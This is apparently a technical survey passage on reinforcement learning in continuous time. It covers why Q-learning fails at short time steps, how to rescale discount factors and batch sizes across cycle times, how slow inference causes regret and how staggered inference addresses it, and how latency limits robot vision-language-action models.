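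The Bellman equation also has a continuous counterpart, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. For the best policy it is

maxₐ [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) ] = −ln(γ) V(s).

The gradient ∇V(s) measures how the value changes with each component of the state, so ∇V · F is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. Under the best action, the reward per second plus the change in value per second equals the value times the discount rate, −ln(γ). Similarly, the income from a fairly priced asset plus its gain in price equals the interest the money would earn elsewhere. If random disturbances also move the state, F describes only the average motion, and the equation gains a term with the second derivatives of V.

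Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, gives an example that can be solved by hand. A point at position x moves at the velocity u that the agent chooses, so dx/dt = u. The reward per second is −x² − u², which penalises both distance from zero and speed. Without discounting (γ = 1), the best value function is V(x) = −x². Its gradient is −2x, so the bracket becomes −x² − u² − 2xu, or −(x + u)². The maximum is zero, at u = −x, as the equation requires. The best policy therefore moves the point towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero.

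### How the Q-function loses the actions

If the agent holds each action for a step of length δt, the Q-function is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δt + γ^δt V(s′).

In a short step the state moves by about F(s, a) δt, so V(s′) is about V(s) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) δt. The discount γ^δt is about 1 + ln(γ) δt. Multiplying out and dropping the terms in δt² leaves

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + δt [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) + ln(γ) V(s) ].

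The action appears only inside the bracket, and δt multiplies the whole bracket. Differences in Q between actions therefore shrink in proportion to δt, while differences between states keep their size. As δt approaches zero, Q becomes equal to V and no longer indicates which action is best. Tallec and colleagues conclude that Q-learning does not exist in continuous time.

In Baird's example, the value is −1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 0. Standing still at x = 1 for one step of δt seconds gives a return about δt lower than the best action does. This gap is 0.1 at ten actions a second and 0.001 at a thousand. A network whose estimates are typically off by 0.01 will usually rank the two actions correctly at the lower rate, but will do little better than chance at the higher one. The moving point is as easy to control at the higher rate, but the gap is smaller because a bad action lasts so short a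 time that the next one can undo it.

The proof requires a smooth value function, which not every task has. When an agent has to swing a pendulum upright, it can do so directly from some starting states, but from others it must first swing the pendulum back and forth a few times. The value jumps at the boundary between these two sets of states, so even a very short action can matter there.

Some algorithms learn the whole distribution of possible returns instead of the average. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the distributions for different actions also become indistinguishable as the agent acts more often, though more slowly than the averages do.

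### Rescaling the advantage

Baird's remedy was to learn the bracket itself. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which it beats the policy's own choice. Dividing by the step gives

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δt,

which tends to the bracket, instead of to zero, as δt shrinks. In the example it tends to −(x + u)². The algorithm, advantage updating, stores V and A separately, so a small error in V no longer swamps the ranking of actions.

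Baird compared it with Q-learning on the same task. For each step length, he trained 100 learners from different random weights and counted the steps until their policies were on average within 0.001 of the best one. For the shortest step shown here, he could run only 10 Q-learners.

| Length of step | Steps needed by Q-learning | Steps needed by advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
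| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.000001 | 10,524,463 | 216 |

Q-learning performed this badly even though Baird tuned its learning rate more carefully than those of advantage updating. However, the constant figure of 216 steps overstates how well advantage updating works. Every step began in a new random state, so 216 steps always supplied 216 varied samples. A real machine sampled every microsecond would barely change state over those 216 steps.

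Tallec and colleagues carried the idea over to neural networks as Deep Advantage Updating. One network estimates V, another produces a score Ā for each action, and the two combine as

Q(s, a) = V(s) + δt [ Ā(s, a) − Ā(s, π(s)) ].

Subtracting the score of the policy's own action π(s) fixes that action's advantage at zero. Otherwise, training could move any amount from V into the advantage without changing Q. Because the advantage is on a scale of 1/δt, even a small shift could become very large.

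Exploration also has to change when the agent acts more often. Many Q-learners explore by taking a random action with a fixed probability at each step. At a thousand steps a second, each random action lasts only a millisecond and their effects average out, so the agent hardly explores. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) describes the same averaging for random policies in general. Tallec and colleagues instead added a random disturbance that fades over a fixed physical time, regardless of the step length δt. They also made the learning rates proportional to δt. If the rates shrink faster than δt, the networks stay at their initial values as δt approaches zero. If they shrink more slowly, the weights can grow without bound in an arbitrarily short physical time.

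Tallec and colleagues tested the simulated walking robots Ant and Half-Cheetah at 20 to 500 actions a second, Bipedal Walker at 100 to 1,000, and the pendulum and the cart and pole at 100 to 2,000. They averaged five runs for each setting. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at every rate on the pendulum, Bipedal Walker and Ant. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on Ant and Half-Cheetah, and its results became more erratic on the pendulum. Noise obscured the comparison on the cart and pole, and on Half-Cheetah the results of Deep Advantage Updating also depended on the rate. The researchers suspect that the cheetah's several mediocre gaits, such as walking on its head, make the value function change abruptly.

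### Settings that count steps

The discount factor causes a separate problem, which also affects algorithms without a Q-function. An agent with a discount factor of γ per step looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. A factor of 0.99 therefore gives a horizon of 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 actions a second but only one second at 100. One second is too short for a car that should brake for something five seconds away. To keep the horizon the same in seconds, the designer raises the old factor to the power of the new step length divided by the old one. In this example, the new factor is 0.99 to the power of 0.1, or about 0.999. Tallec and colleagues applied this rule to DQN and DDPG too, so a shorter horizon doesn't explain why those algorithms failed.

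A discount factor so close to 1 weakens the usual proof that Q-learning converges, which relies on each round of updates multiplying the error by at most γ. The proof guarantees that the error halves within 69 rounds when γ is 0.99, and within 693 when it is 0.999. For environments that follow a differential equation with random noise, *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) gives convergence results that do not weaken as the time step shrinks.

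Any other setting counted in steps also covers a different length of time when the step length changes. Tallec and colleagues kept a memory of one million past steps at every rate. That memory holds almost 14 hours of experience with 50-millisecond steps, but only 33 minutes with 2-millisecond steps.

### Cycle times on a robot arm

Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested whether an algorithm's usual settings still work when the cycle time changes. They used SAC and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of experience with its current policy and improving that policy. In simulation, an arm had to reach a target. They fixed the physics step at 2 milliseconds, because changing it can change how the simulated arm behaves, and repeated each action until the agent chose the next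 one.

With a cycle time of 4 milliseconds, PPO failed to learn the task using its usual settings. A batch of 2,000 samples covers 32 seconds at 16 milliseconds per action but only 8 seconds at 4 milliseconds, which is little more than three attempts at the task. Increasing the batch size in inverse proportion to the cycle time kept the duration of each batch constant and prevented the failure.

Rescaling the discount factor to match the cycle time sometimes hurt performance. For SAC with a 16-millisecond cycle, the best factor in the reaching task was about 0.851, a horizon of a tenth of a second, whereas the usual 0.99 gives 1.6 seconds. Rescaling 0.99 for a 4-millisecond cycle preserves the 1.6-second horizon, while leaving it unchanged shortens the horizon to 0.4 seconds, which is closer to the best value. In a double-pendulum task, the best factor was 0.9987, or about 12 seconds, and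 the unscaled 0.99 was especially harmful at short cycles. Rescaling preserves the horizon whether or not it suits the task, so the designer should first tune the factor at one cycle time. For PPO, Farrahi and Mahmood lower the factor for longer cycles but don't raise it for shorter ones, because raising it hurt performance, perhaps by making the estimated policy improvements noisier.

They then trained a real robot arm to bring its fingertip to a target by moving two joints. With settings that worked at a cycle time of 40 milliseconds, PPO did significantly worse at 10, but making the batch four times as large restored its performance. They also tested SAC after lengthening the cycle time from 40 to 120 milliseconds. The usual discount factor of 0.99 performed poorly there. The value tuned at 40 milliseconds, 0.923, did a little better, and rescaling it to 0.786 brought performance almost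 back to its peak. Each PPO run took 100 minutes on the robot, so retuning everything for each candidate cycle time would take a lot of robot time.

The arm gained little from acting four times as often. With the larger batch, the 10-millisecond agent's final performance was equal to or slightly above the 40-millisecond agent's. In theory, a shorter cycle can't lower the best possible return, but it may not raise it. Farrahi and Mahmood also assumed that computing an action always fits within the cycle. A policy that needs 30 milliseconds on a single processor cannot act every 10, and an agent that acts too seldom loses reward compared with the best possible behaviour, a loss called regret.

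### Actions of varying length

A fixed cycle time is a compromise if an agent has to react quickly at some moments and can wait at others. A semi-Markov decision process removes the need for one. When the agent takes action a in state s, the environment determines both the next state s′ and the time τ until the next decision, and the Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

Q(s, a) = E[ ∫₀^τ γᵗ r dt + γ^τ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ].

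The agent collects reward throughout the action and discounts the value of the next state according to how much time has passed. If an action lasts two seconds, the discount covers two seconds, however many steps a simulator needs for it.

The standard formulation does not by itself describe an environment that changes while the agent thinks, because it assumes that action a begins in the state s that the agent has just observed, and τ measures only how long the action lasts after the choice. Suppose a robot thinks for 100 milliseconds while its previous action continues, then holds its new action for 400 milliseconds. The designer has to add the action in progress to the state, as with a fixed delay, and also start each transition when the agent starts thinking. Muppidi and colleagues' semi-Markov process, with its faster policy, covers this case.

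Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *When to Sense and Control?*, train a policy to choose both an action and how long to hold it. They either penalize each decision or limit the number of decisions, because otherwise the agent would do best by deciding as often as possible. An ordinary algorithm such as SAC can then solve the problem. In a pendulum task, a penalty of 0.1 per decision reduced the number of decisions from 200 to 24. The policy applied full torque for long stretches until the pendulum reached the top, then switched to short actions to keep it balanced. The agent still solved the task when limited to five decisions. Larger random disturbances generally led to more frequent decisions. Shortening the minimum action duration did not hurt this version of SAC, but it made ordinary SAC perform worse.

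The agent observes the environment only when it makes a decision. This makes sense in a greenhouse, where each inspection takes someone's time, but a robot whose camera is running anyway would waste information by ignoring the images while it holds an action for half a second. The formulation also treats each decision as instantaneous.

The timing of observations also affects learning. In *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025) have an agent learn a model of F and give it extra reward for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Under their assumptions, the agent's average performance approaches the best possible, but only if it takes more measurements in each successive episode. With a fixed number per episode, too much uncertainty remains about what happens between measurements. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning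 in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) studies agents that can't choose their timing because their opportunities to decide arrive at random.

### Why finer data can be worse

*Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) cites numerical instability and much slower learning as reasons to derive a method in continuous time rather than discretise first. But such a method usually still has to learn from samples, and according to *Optimal-PhiBE* (2025), infinitely many continuous motions can produce the same samples. For example, a wheel that turns exactly once between two camera images appears to stand still. *Discretization error from regularized Reinforcement Learning to continuous-time stochastic control* (2026) adds that many continuous-time methods replace integrals with sums when they run on sampled data.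 These methods then implicitly solve the discrete problem, and their analyses typically don't account for the resulting error.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data*, study an agent that learns from a fixed set of samples. They avoid the collapse of the Q-function by learning V + A/β, where β is the discount rate −ln(γ). Because A is multiplied by 1/β instead of the time step δt used in the ordinary Q-function, the differences between actions no longer shrink as the step gets shorter.

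Short steps still cause problems because they make the data noisier. In one of the paper's tests, the state moves at a velocity of at most 1, plus random noise. Estimating the velocity from one sample means dividing the change in state by the step length δt, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1/√δt. That is about 7 for a step of 0.02 and 100 for a step of 0.0001. With 2,000 samples, the learned policy fell short of the best possible score of 2 by 0.003 at a step of 0.02 and by 0.82 at a step of 0.0001. A policy based only on the immediate reward fell short by 0.011. With 10,000 samples, the best step tested was 0.3.

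These figures compare equal numbers of samples, and 2,000 samples at a step of 0.0001 cover only a fifth of a unit of time. In the bound that Yao and colleagues prove, the sampling error depends mainly on the total time covered, which is the number of samples multiplied by the step. Someone who records a robot for a fixed hour should therefore lose much less by sampling finely. However, the bound assumes independent samples, and consecutive readings from one robot are not independent.

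They also trained policies on cart-and-pole data with a step of 0.12 seconds and then ran them at other rates. At the training rate, a standard discrete-time method kept the pole up for an average of 5.4 seconds, and their method kept it up for 1.2. When the policies updated their actions 100 times as often, the standard method's average fell to 3.2 seconds and theirs rose to 8.9. Running a trained policy faster can therefore make it worse.

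### How a bad rate shows itself in training

A poorly chosen action rate is easiest to see when learning curves are plotted against physical time, because plotting against steps makes an agent with short cycles look slow regardless of what it has learned. Farrahi and Mahmood's PPO curves levelled off early when the cycle was too short for the settings, and at 4 milliseconds the return stayed near zero. SAC's curves at 4 and 8 milliseconds dropped sharply as soon as the agent began using its learned policy, then recovered. Training may also fail to settle. At the shortest step and with the fewest samples, 34 of Yao and colleagues' 100 runs were still changing after 20 rounds of improvement.

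A more direct check for a Q-learner is to train two networks from different random starting weights and compare their estimated action values. If the estimates differ between the networks by more than the gap between the best action and the next best, the ranking of actions is mostly noise.

A cycle that is too long tends to slow learning, because the agent gathers fewer samples and makes fewer updates in the same time. SAC with a 64-millisecond cycle learned slowly throughout and never overtook the agents with shorter cycles. Settings tuned for another rate can produce similar learning curves, so rescaling the batch size and retuning the discount factor is worth trying before changing the rate. If an agent with a long cycle still does badly after that, it is probably reacting too late.

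Average reward per observation can hide the problem. In the cart-and-pole test at the training rate, Yao and colleagues' method averaged slightly more reward than the standard method while the pole was up (0.595 against 0.581), but it dropped the pole in less than a quarter of the time.

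## Estimating what slow inference costs, and acting in every frame despite it

If a policy needs 30 milliseconds to choose an action, three copies running on separate processors and started 10 milliseconds apart can together act every 10 milliseconds, but each action is still based on an observation that is 30 milliseconds old. Slow inference loses reward by leaving frames without an action and by making actions out of date, and extra processors help only with the missing actions. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) work out how large each loss can become and test a way to reduce it.

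### The three parts of regret

They measure regret against an ideal agent that follows the best policy and chooses a fresh action in every frame without delay. Let T be the time elapsed, f the length of a frame, c the average cycle time and h the inference time, so that the agent has taken T/c actions. Their theorem splits the regret into three parts:

R(T) = R_learning(T) + R_inaction(T) + R_delay(T).

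Learning regret arises even if the environment waits, because the agent has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. In the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

√(T / c),

the square root of the number of actions. After 100 times as many actions the total has grown tenfold, so the average loss per action has fallen to a tenth. The bound assumes that the agent manages to learn from every one of its actions.

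Inaction regret is the reward lost in frames that the default action fills. In the worst case it grows in proportion to

(T / c) × (c − f) / f.

A cycle contains c/f frames and the agent supplies an action for one of them, so the default action fills the remaining (c − f)/f frames. The proof uses an environment in which any action the agent chooses leads to a state with reward 1, while the default action leads to a state with reward 0, so each default frame reduces the total reward by exactly 1.

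Delay regret comes from acting on old observations. In the worst case it grows at least in proportion to

(T / c) × (1 − pᵈ),

where d is the delay in frames (h/f, rounded up) and p measures how predictable the environment is. For each combination of state and action, one state is the most likely to come next, and p is the lowest probability that any of these most likely states has. In a deterministic environment p is 1 and there is no delay regret. The proof imagines a very large ring of states, each with its own correct action. In every frame the environment stays in its state with probability p and otherwise moves on to the next one. The agent's action is right only if the environment has stayed in the same state throughout the delay, which happens with probability pᵈ. Even if p is 0.99, the agent loses 6% of the reward at a delay of 6 frames and 45% at a delay of 60.

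This version of the bound counts every unpredictable change as harmful. A tighter version in the paper's appendix counts only changes that alter the best action. For example, the clouds behind a racing car may be hard to predict, but they don't affect how the car should steer.

### Why a slow model keeps losing reward however long it learns

If a single model starts each computation when the last one ends, its cycle time equals its inference time. If it needs six frames per action, the default fills five of them. With more experience, the model chooses better actions and its average learning regret approaches zero. Experience doesn't reduce the regret from the other five frames, because the formula for inaction regret doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. A larger network may choose better actions, but it takes longer and so acts in even fewer frames.

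In the flipping-light example, the best policy is already known, so there is no learning regret. With five-frame inference, a single model supplies an action in one frame out of five, and that action is right 66.4% of the time. If the default action scores nothing, the average score is 0.133, which is 0.867 below a perfect score of 1. Inaction accounts for 0.8 of that loss and delay for 0.067.

If the default repeats the last action instead, the same model scores 0.610. The bound on inaction regret describes the worst case, in which the default action is always bad, so it can greatly overstate the loss when the default is sensible. For the light, acting in every frame with the same delay would raise the score only from 0.610 to 0.664. The bound on delay regret also overstates the loss here. With p = 0.9 and a delay of five frames, the formula 1 − pᵈ gives a loss of 0.41, but the actual loss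 is 0.336 because the light sometimes flips back, which can't happen in the proof because its ring of states is too large. Anyone who wants to know how much slow inference hurts performance in a particular environment has to measure it, and the easiest measurement is the score of the default action alone.

### Staggered inference

Riemer and colleagues run several copies of the model and start them at offset times. If inference takes five frames, five copies started one frame apart will finish one per frame. Copies that start together also finish together, and their actions overwrite one another. With offset starts, the cycle time is either the inference time divided by the number of copies or one frame, whichever is larger. (The paper's main text prints the smaller of the two, but its appendix makes clear that the larger is meant.) The number of copies needed to act in every frame therefore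 grows in proportion to the inference time.

For the flipping light, the scores are as follows.

| Copies of a model with five-frame inference | Default scores nothing | Default repeats the last action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.610 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.639 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.664 |

Five copies remove the inaction regret but raise the delay regret from 0.067 to 0.336, because the agent now acts on old information in all five frames instead of one. This is still far better than leaving four frames to a useless default. The rise in delay regret also explains why its bound contains the number of actions, T/c.

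The copies must stay evenly spaced even when some computations take longer than others, and the paper gives two algorithms for this. Maximum Time Inference Staggering tracks the longest inference time so far and makes every copy wait that long before its action takes effect. When a computation takes even longer, the other copies pause briefly to restore the spacing. Expected Time Inference Staggering uses the average inference time, and each copy acts as soon as it finishes. It needs fewer copies, but its actions arrive at irregular intervals, which makes the problem harder to learn.

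The difference is large if a few computations are much slower than the rest. For example, the policy from the latency check takes 40 milliseconds instead of 10 for one decision in a hundred. At 60 frames per second, the algorithm that uses the maximum needs three copies of it and delays every action by three frames. The algorithm that uses the average needs one copy and leaves about 2% of frames to the default action, if each computation starts at the beginning of a frame. On the flipping light, three copies with a three-frame delay would score 0.756, while the single copy would score 0.88 even if the default action scored nothing. Waiting for the slowest computation makes sense when inference times hardly vary. Riemer and colleagues found that the times hardly varied for their networks, and they used the maximum-based algorithm in their experiments.

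Staggering rules out state augmentation, because when one copy starts, the others are still computing the pending actions. This does not hurt performance on the flipping light, but in most environments it makes the present harder to predict.

### Results in Pokémon, Tetris and Atari games

To test staggering, Riemer and colleagues used DQN with networks of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters. They ran Game Boy games at the console's 59.7275 frames per second and Atari games at 60. The default action was to press no buttons.

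In *Pokémon Blue*, one test gave the agent 295 battles and another gave it 93 encounters with wild Pokémon. The agent had to win each battle or catch each Pokémon before going on to the next. The game waits for the player's choice, so a slow player can still finish it. A sequential agent acted every 5 frames with 1 million parameters, every 8 with 10 million and every 70 with 100 million. The largest model therefore left 69 of every 70 frames to the default action. With staggered inference, a model of that size won battles and caught Pokémon much faster than the sequential agent did. The smaller models gained less, as one would expect in a game that can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button.

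The staggered agent made about as much progress per button press as the sequential one. Its whole advantage came from pressing buttons more often, and the age of its observations made no measurable difference. That is plausible in a game where nothing changes between choices, but it also means *Pokémon Blue* is an easy test of how well an agent copes with delay.

Learning can also delay an agent, since computing an update usually takes longer than choosing an action. Riemer and colleagues therefore ran several learning processes that took turns updating the network, an older technique that prevents them from overwriting each other's work. The number of processes needed to learn from every frame grew roughly in proportion to the time per update and to the size of the network. Larger batches used the processors more efficiently but meant the network was updated less often. In *Pokémon Blue*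 the agents learned from every fifth frame, since learning from every frame brought no benefit. One baseline pooled its learning processes into a single update with a batch 33 times as large, so it updated the network 33 times less often. Combining staggered inference with staggered learning gave the best results as the models grew.

Inaction does more harm in *Tetris*, because a piece left alone lands in the wrong place and stays there. Each agent started with a recording of one game played by a person and then learned over 2,000 games of its own. The sequential agents did no better than random play, even with 1 million parameters. The staggered agents scored much higher, but their scores still fell as the models grew. They were acting in every frame, so the remaining loss came from delay, which was 596 frames, or ten seconds, for the billion-parameter model.

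Staggering worked better in the more predictable Atari games. In Krull, agents beat the human benchmark despite long delays. In Boxing, the opponent moves at random, so a punch aimed at its old position misses. Riemer and colleagues found human-level play very difficult there even with a delay of three frames, or 50 milliseconds. People take about a fifth of a second, or 12 frames, to react to what they see, so delay alone can't fully explain the difficulty. Human players probably anticipate the opponent, and these agents had no way of knowing what their own pending actions would be.

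The Atari tests also included a network with 30 layers instead of 15 but the same number of parameters. The deeper network took longer to compute an action, and the gap between the staggered and the sequential agents widened.

For *Tetris* and the Atari games, Riemer and colleagues measured the delay and inaction of each large model, then trained a small network under the same conditions. This isolates the effect of slow inference from the difficulty of training large networks, but it means the plotted scores don't show how well a billion-parameter network would play. Runs with the full-sized models followed the same general trend. Play in *Pokémon Blue* and *Tetris* was well below human level, and they warn that more intricate strategies would probably suffer more from delay.

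### Running the layers of one network in parallel

Staggering cannot make an action more up to date, because every observation still has to pass through the whole network. Anokhin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, change how the network processes observations. Normally, an observation passes through all the layers before the next one enters, so most layers are idle at any moment. In their network, each layer starts on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result. If each of five layers takes one frame, the network produces an action in every frame.

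By itself, this gives the same result as five staggered copies. The network acts in every frame, but on information that is five frames old, and it scores 0.664 on the flipping light. Anokhin and colleagues therefore add temporal skip connections, which let an observation skip some layers. The newest observation can go straight to the last layer and affect the action one frame later, while older observations have passed through more layers. In a maze, for example, the network can use old observations to work out the layout, which doesn't change, and the newest one to see where the agent is.

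The exponent in the bound on delay regret falls from the time needed to run all the layers to the time needed to run one. For the light, this raises the best possible score from 0.664 to 0.90, assuming a single layer is enough to detect whether the light is on.

The short path also lets the network use recent actions as input again, since it has already chosen them by the time the newest observation reaches the last layer. The same observation can lead to different situations, depending on what the agent has done since, so without these actions as input, the environment seems to change as the policy changes. This can make learning unstable even if the environment is deterministic.

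Anokhin and colleagues tested the design with SAC on four simulated MuJoCo robots. The table gives the average return over three runs after a million steps. The networks had three layers, and all except the one without delay received recent actions as input.

| Network | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 11,739 | 4,415 | 3,595 | 2,672 |
| Parallel layers, 1 frame each | 6,735 | 3,920 | 3,502 | 2,666 |
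| The same with skip connections | 8,037 | 3,561 | 2,976 | 3,499 |
| Parallel layers, 4 frames each | 2,813 | 2,716 | 1,512 | 1,005 |
| The same with skip connections | 3,375 | 3,206 | 1,911 | 3,369 |

With one frame per layer, the skip connections helped on HalfCheetah and Hopper but not on Walker or Ant, where the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With four frames per layer, they helped on all four robots and more than tripled the return on Hopper. Hopper's return was even higher than without delay, but this comparison overstates the method's benefit because the robot repeats each action when there are four frames per layer. Plain SAC without delay also did better on Hopper when it repeated actions, reaching about 3,500.

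Performance fell most on HalfCheetah. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, Anokhin and colleagues trained the parallel network to imitate a policy that scored 11,000 without delay. The network scored only 7,590, about the same as when it had learned by itself. They conclude that the short path, which has a single layer, cannot extract enough from the newest observation. When they halved the time between observations, the network reached 87% of the return achieved without delay.

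In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, skip connections and recent actions raised the score in Breakout from 7.9 to 17.0, compared with 20.8 without delay. In Space Invaders they raised it from 35 to 74, still far below the 297 scored without delay. On full Atari games, the skip connections made little difference. In Boxing, the score fell from 21.4 without delay to 2.8 with parallel layers and 2.6 with skip connections, which agrees with Riemer and colleagues' findings for that game.

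The paper also compares parallel layers with an ordinary sequential network and finds that they perform far better. On HalfCheetah, for example, the sequential network reached 25% of the return achieved without delay, while the parallel network reached 57%, or 68% with skip connections. However, the sequential figures come from runs of a parallel network with three frames per layer. That network acts every three frames, as a sequential one would, but its information is nine frames old instead of three, so the true advantage of parallel layers is probably smaller.

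All of these experiments assume that computing every layer at once takes no longer than computing one, which real hardware doesn't achieve. On an A100 data-centre graphics processor, a 100-layer network ran 350% faster in parallel than sequentially, whereas perfect parallelism would have made it 100 times as fast. On an ordinary 32-core processor, the gain was 6% for ten layers and at most 1% for more than twenty. The agents in the experiments had no more than five layers, so the networks that learned well were not the ones that gained most from running in parallel. The article from Mila recommends computing layers in parallel where staggering is not an option, and suggests combining the two where it is.

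### What acting in every frame costs

Staggering lets an agent act more often by using more processors. Riemer and colleagues gave each copy of the model its own processor core and spread the larger models over several machines. A model with a delay of 596 frames needs about 600 copies to act in every frame, and the agent still reacts ten seconds late. If each copy stores a billion four-byte parameters, the copies take up 2.4 terabytes of memory in total.

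A robot usually has a single graphics processor, and several copies of the network running on it would compete for memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from memory. If reading the parameters takes up most of the inference time, two copies that read them separately will each run at about half speed, and staggering them gains nothing. The copies could share each reading, since they use the same parameters, but then they would have to run in step and could not be staggered. Riemer and colleagues assume ideal hardware and leave these trade-offs to later work.

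Improving the default action may require fewer processors than running more copies of the model. Riemer and colleagues suggest using a second, faster model that also learns to choose the default, and making the default safe enough that relying on it does no lasting harm. In the flipping-light example, replacing a useless default with one that repeats the last action raises the score from 0.133 to 0.610 without any extra processors. Adding four more copies of the model then raises it by only another 0.054.

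### Will faster hardware make the problem disappear?

Small policies already compute an action well within one frame, and large ones may do so in a few years. The best evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 of these models on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor, a computer designed for robots. One computation took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. The simulated robot carries out an action every 50 milliseconds, so none of the models finished within a frame. In 10 of the 19 configurations tested, the model still kept up because each computation produced several future actions. This keeps the robot from sitting idle, but the later actions are based on even older observations.

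Designers can make inference much faster without waiting for a new chip. Using better software, Xu and colleagues made one model, π0.5, run 7.2 times as fast on the same chip and another, GR00T N1.7, 2.6 times as fast. They also found that the number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in inference time. The number of steps a model had to carry out one after another mattered more. The slowest model generated its actions as 208 tokens, each of which required another pass through the network.

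These gains don't transfer reliably from one chip to another. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, found that compiling GR00T made it faster on an H100, a data-centre processor, but slower on the Thor. Before optimisation, only one of their seven models finished within 50 milliseconds even on the H100, and the slowest took 484 milliseconds.

New chips have helped less than their specifications suggest. In *Characterizing VLA Models*, Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026) ran a model with 7 billion parameters on the Thor and its predecessor, the Orin. The Thor has five times the computing power but ran the model only 1.4 times as fast, still at least 200 times too slow for ten actions a second. The limit was memory bandwidth, which had risen only from 203 to 273 gigabytes per second. At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies 14 gigabytes, so the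 Thor needs at least 51 milliseconds to read it, which it must do for every token. Storing each parameter in four bits would cut this to 13 milliseconds. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates that π0.5 and a similar model, RDT, already approach or exceed the Orin's limits at five computations a second.

According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the computing power of NVIDIA's graphics processors rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their bandwidth rose only 17-fold, and the gap will keep growing. Another 17-fold gain in bandwidth over ten years would still cut a model's inference time from 500 milliseconds to about 30, provided that nobody made the model larger.

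But developers do make their models larger. Vishwanathan and colleagues simulated models with up to 100 billion parameters on hypothetical robot computers with up to eight times the Thor's bandwidth, and these still fell short of ten actions a second. Ma and Patterson add that reasoning models generate many tokens before they answer, which lengthens the wait on any chip. Faster hardware solves the problem for a given model in a given environment, and a designer who is content with today's small policies may never face it again, but it will keep returning if each gain in speed is used for a larger model or longer reasoning. The environment may also speed up if it contains other agents, since an opponent or a rival trader can buy the same chips.

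## Computing a robot's next movements while it carries out the current ones

A robot can make its environment wait by standing still while it computes, as long as nothing else around it moves. Many robots stop, take a picture, compute the next movement, carry it out and stop again. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose robot models, long ran its models this way because a robot that starts each movement from rest can't jerk from one movement into the next. The company's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains why it gave up the practice.

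A robot that stops to compute its next movements loses time. If it moves for 500 milliseconds and then computes for 90, it stands still 15% of the time. If the model needs 290 milliseconds, the share rises to 37%. The pauses also make the robot's movements worse. These models learn from recordings of people operating the robot, and people don't stop every half second, so the pauses put the robot in situations that are missing from the training data.

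### Telling the policy what the arm is already doing

In *Thinking While Moving*, Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020) removed the pauses between the movements of a robot arm that learned to grasp objects by reinforcement learning. They call control with pauses "blocking" and control without them "concurrent". In concurrent control, the camera takes its picture while the arm is still moving, and the arm switches to the new action as soon as the policy has chosen it, even if the old action is unfinished.

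The policy therefore needs information about what the arm will do before the switch. In theory, the previous action and the time between the picture and the switch are enough as extra inputs. That time is hard to predict on a real robot, so Xiao and colleagues also tried an input they call the vector-to-go, the part of the previous action that the arm has not yet completed when the camera takes the picture. If the arm has to move 10 centimetres to the left and has already moved 4, the vector-to-go is 6 centimetres to the left.

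Let u be the action still running, h the time from the picture to the switch, c the time between pictures, and s′ the state at the moment of the switch. The Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

Q(s, u, a) = r(s, u) + γ^(h/c) E[ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a, a′) ].

If h equals c, this equation is the same as Ramstedt and Pal's for a one-step delay. More generally, the switch can come at any point in the cycle, and the discount covers only the part of the cycle that has passed. Xiao and colleagues prove that the general equation keeps the property that Q-learning's convergence depends on.

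They tested it in simulation with an arm that picked objects out of a bin. All the policies in the table received a small penalty for each step.

| Control | Successful grasps | Length of an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 91.5% | 121 s |
| Concurrent, no extra input | 83.8% | 97 s |
| Concurrent, with the previous action | 92.7% | 87 s |
| Concurrent, with the vector-to-go | 92.6% | 83 s |

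The arm that kept moving was faster than the one that stopped, but without the extra input it dropped or missed more objects. Adding the input made it faster still, and it then grasped as reliably as the arm that stopped.

The concurrent policy did less well on the physical robot. It took 11.5 seconds, compared with 22.6 for the blocking policy, but its success rate was 68.6%, compared with 81.4%. The paper calls these rates comparable, which is generous for a gap of 13 percentage points. Counting only the time in which the policy runs, the concurrent arm makes about 3.6 successful grasps a minute and the blocking arm 2.2. The concurrent arm is therefore better for emptying a bin of toys, but probably not a bin of wine glasses, which a failed grasp could break.

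### One handover, frame by frame

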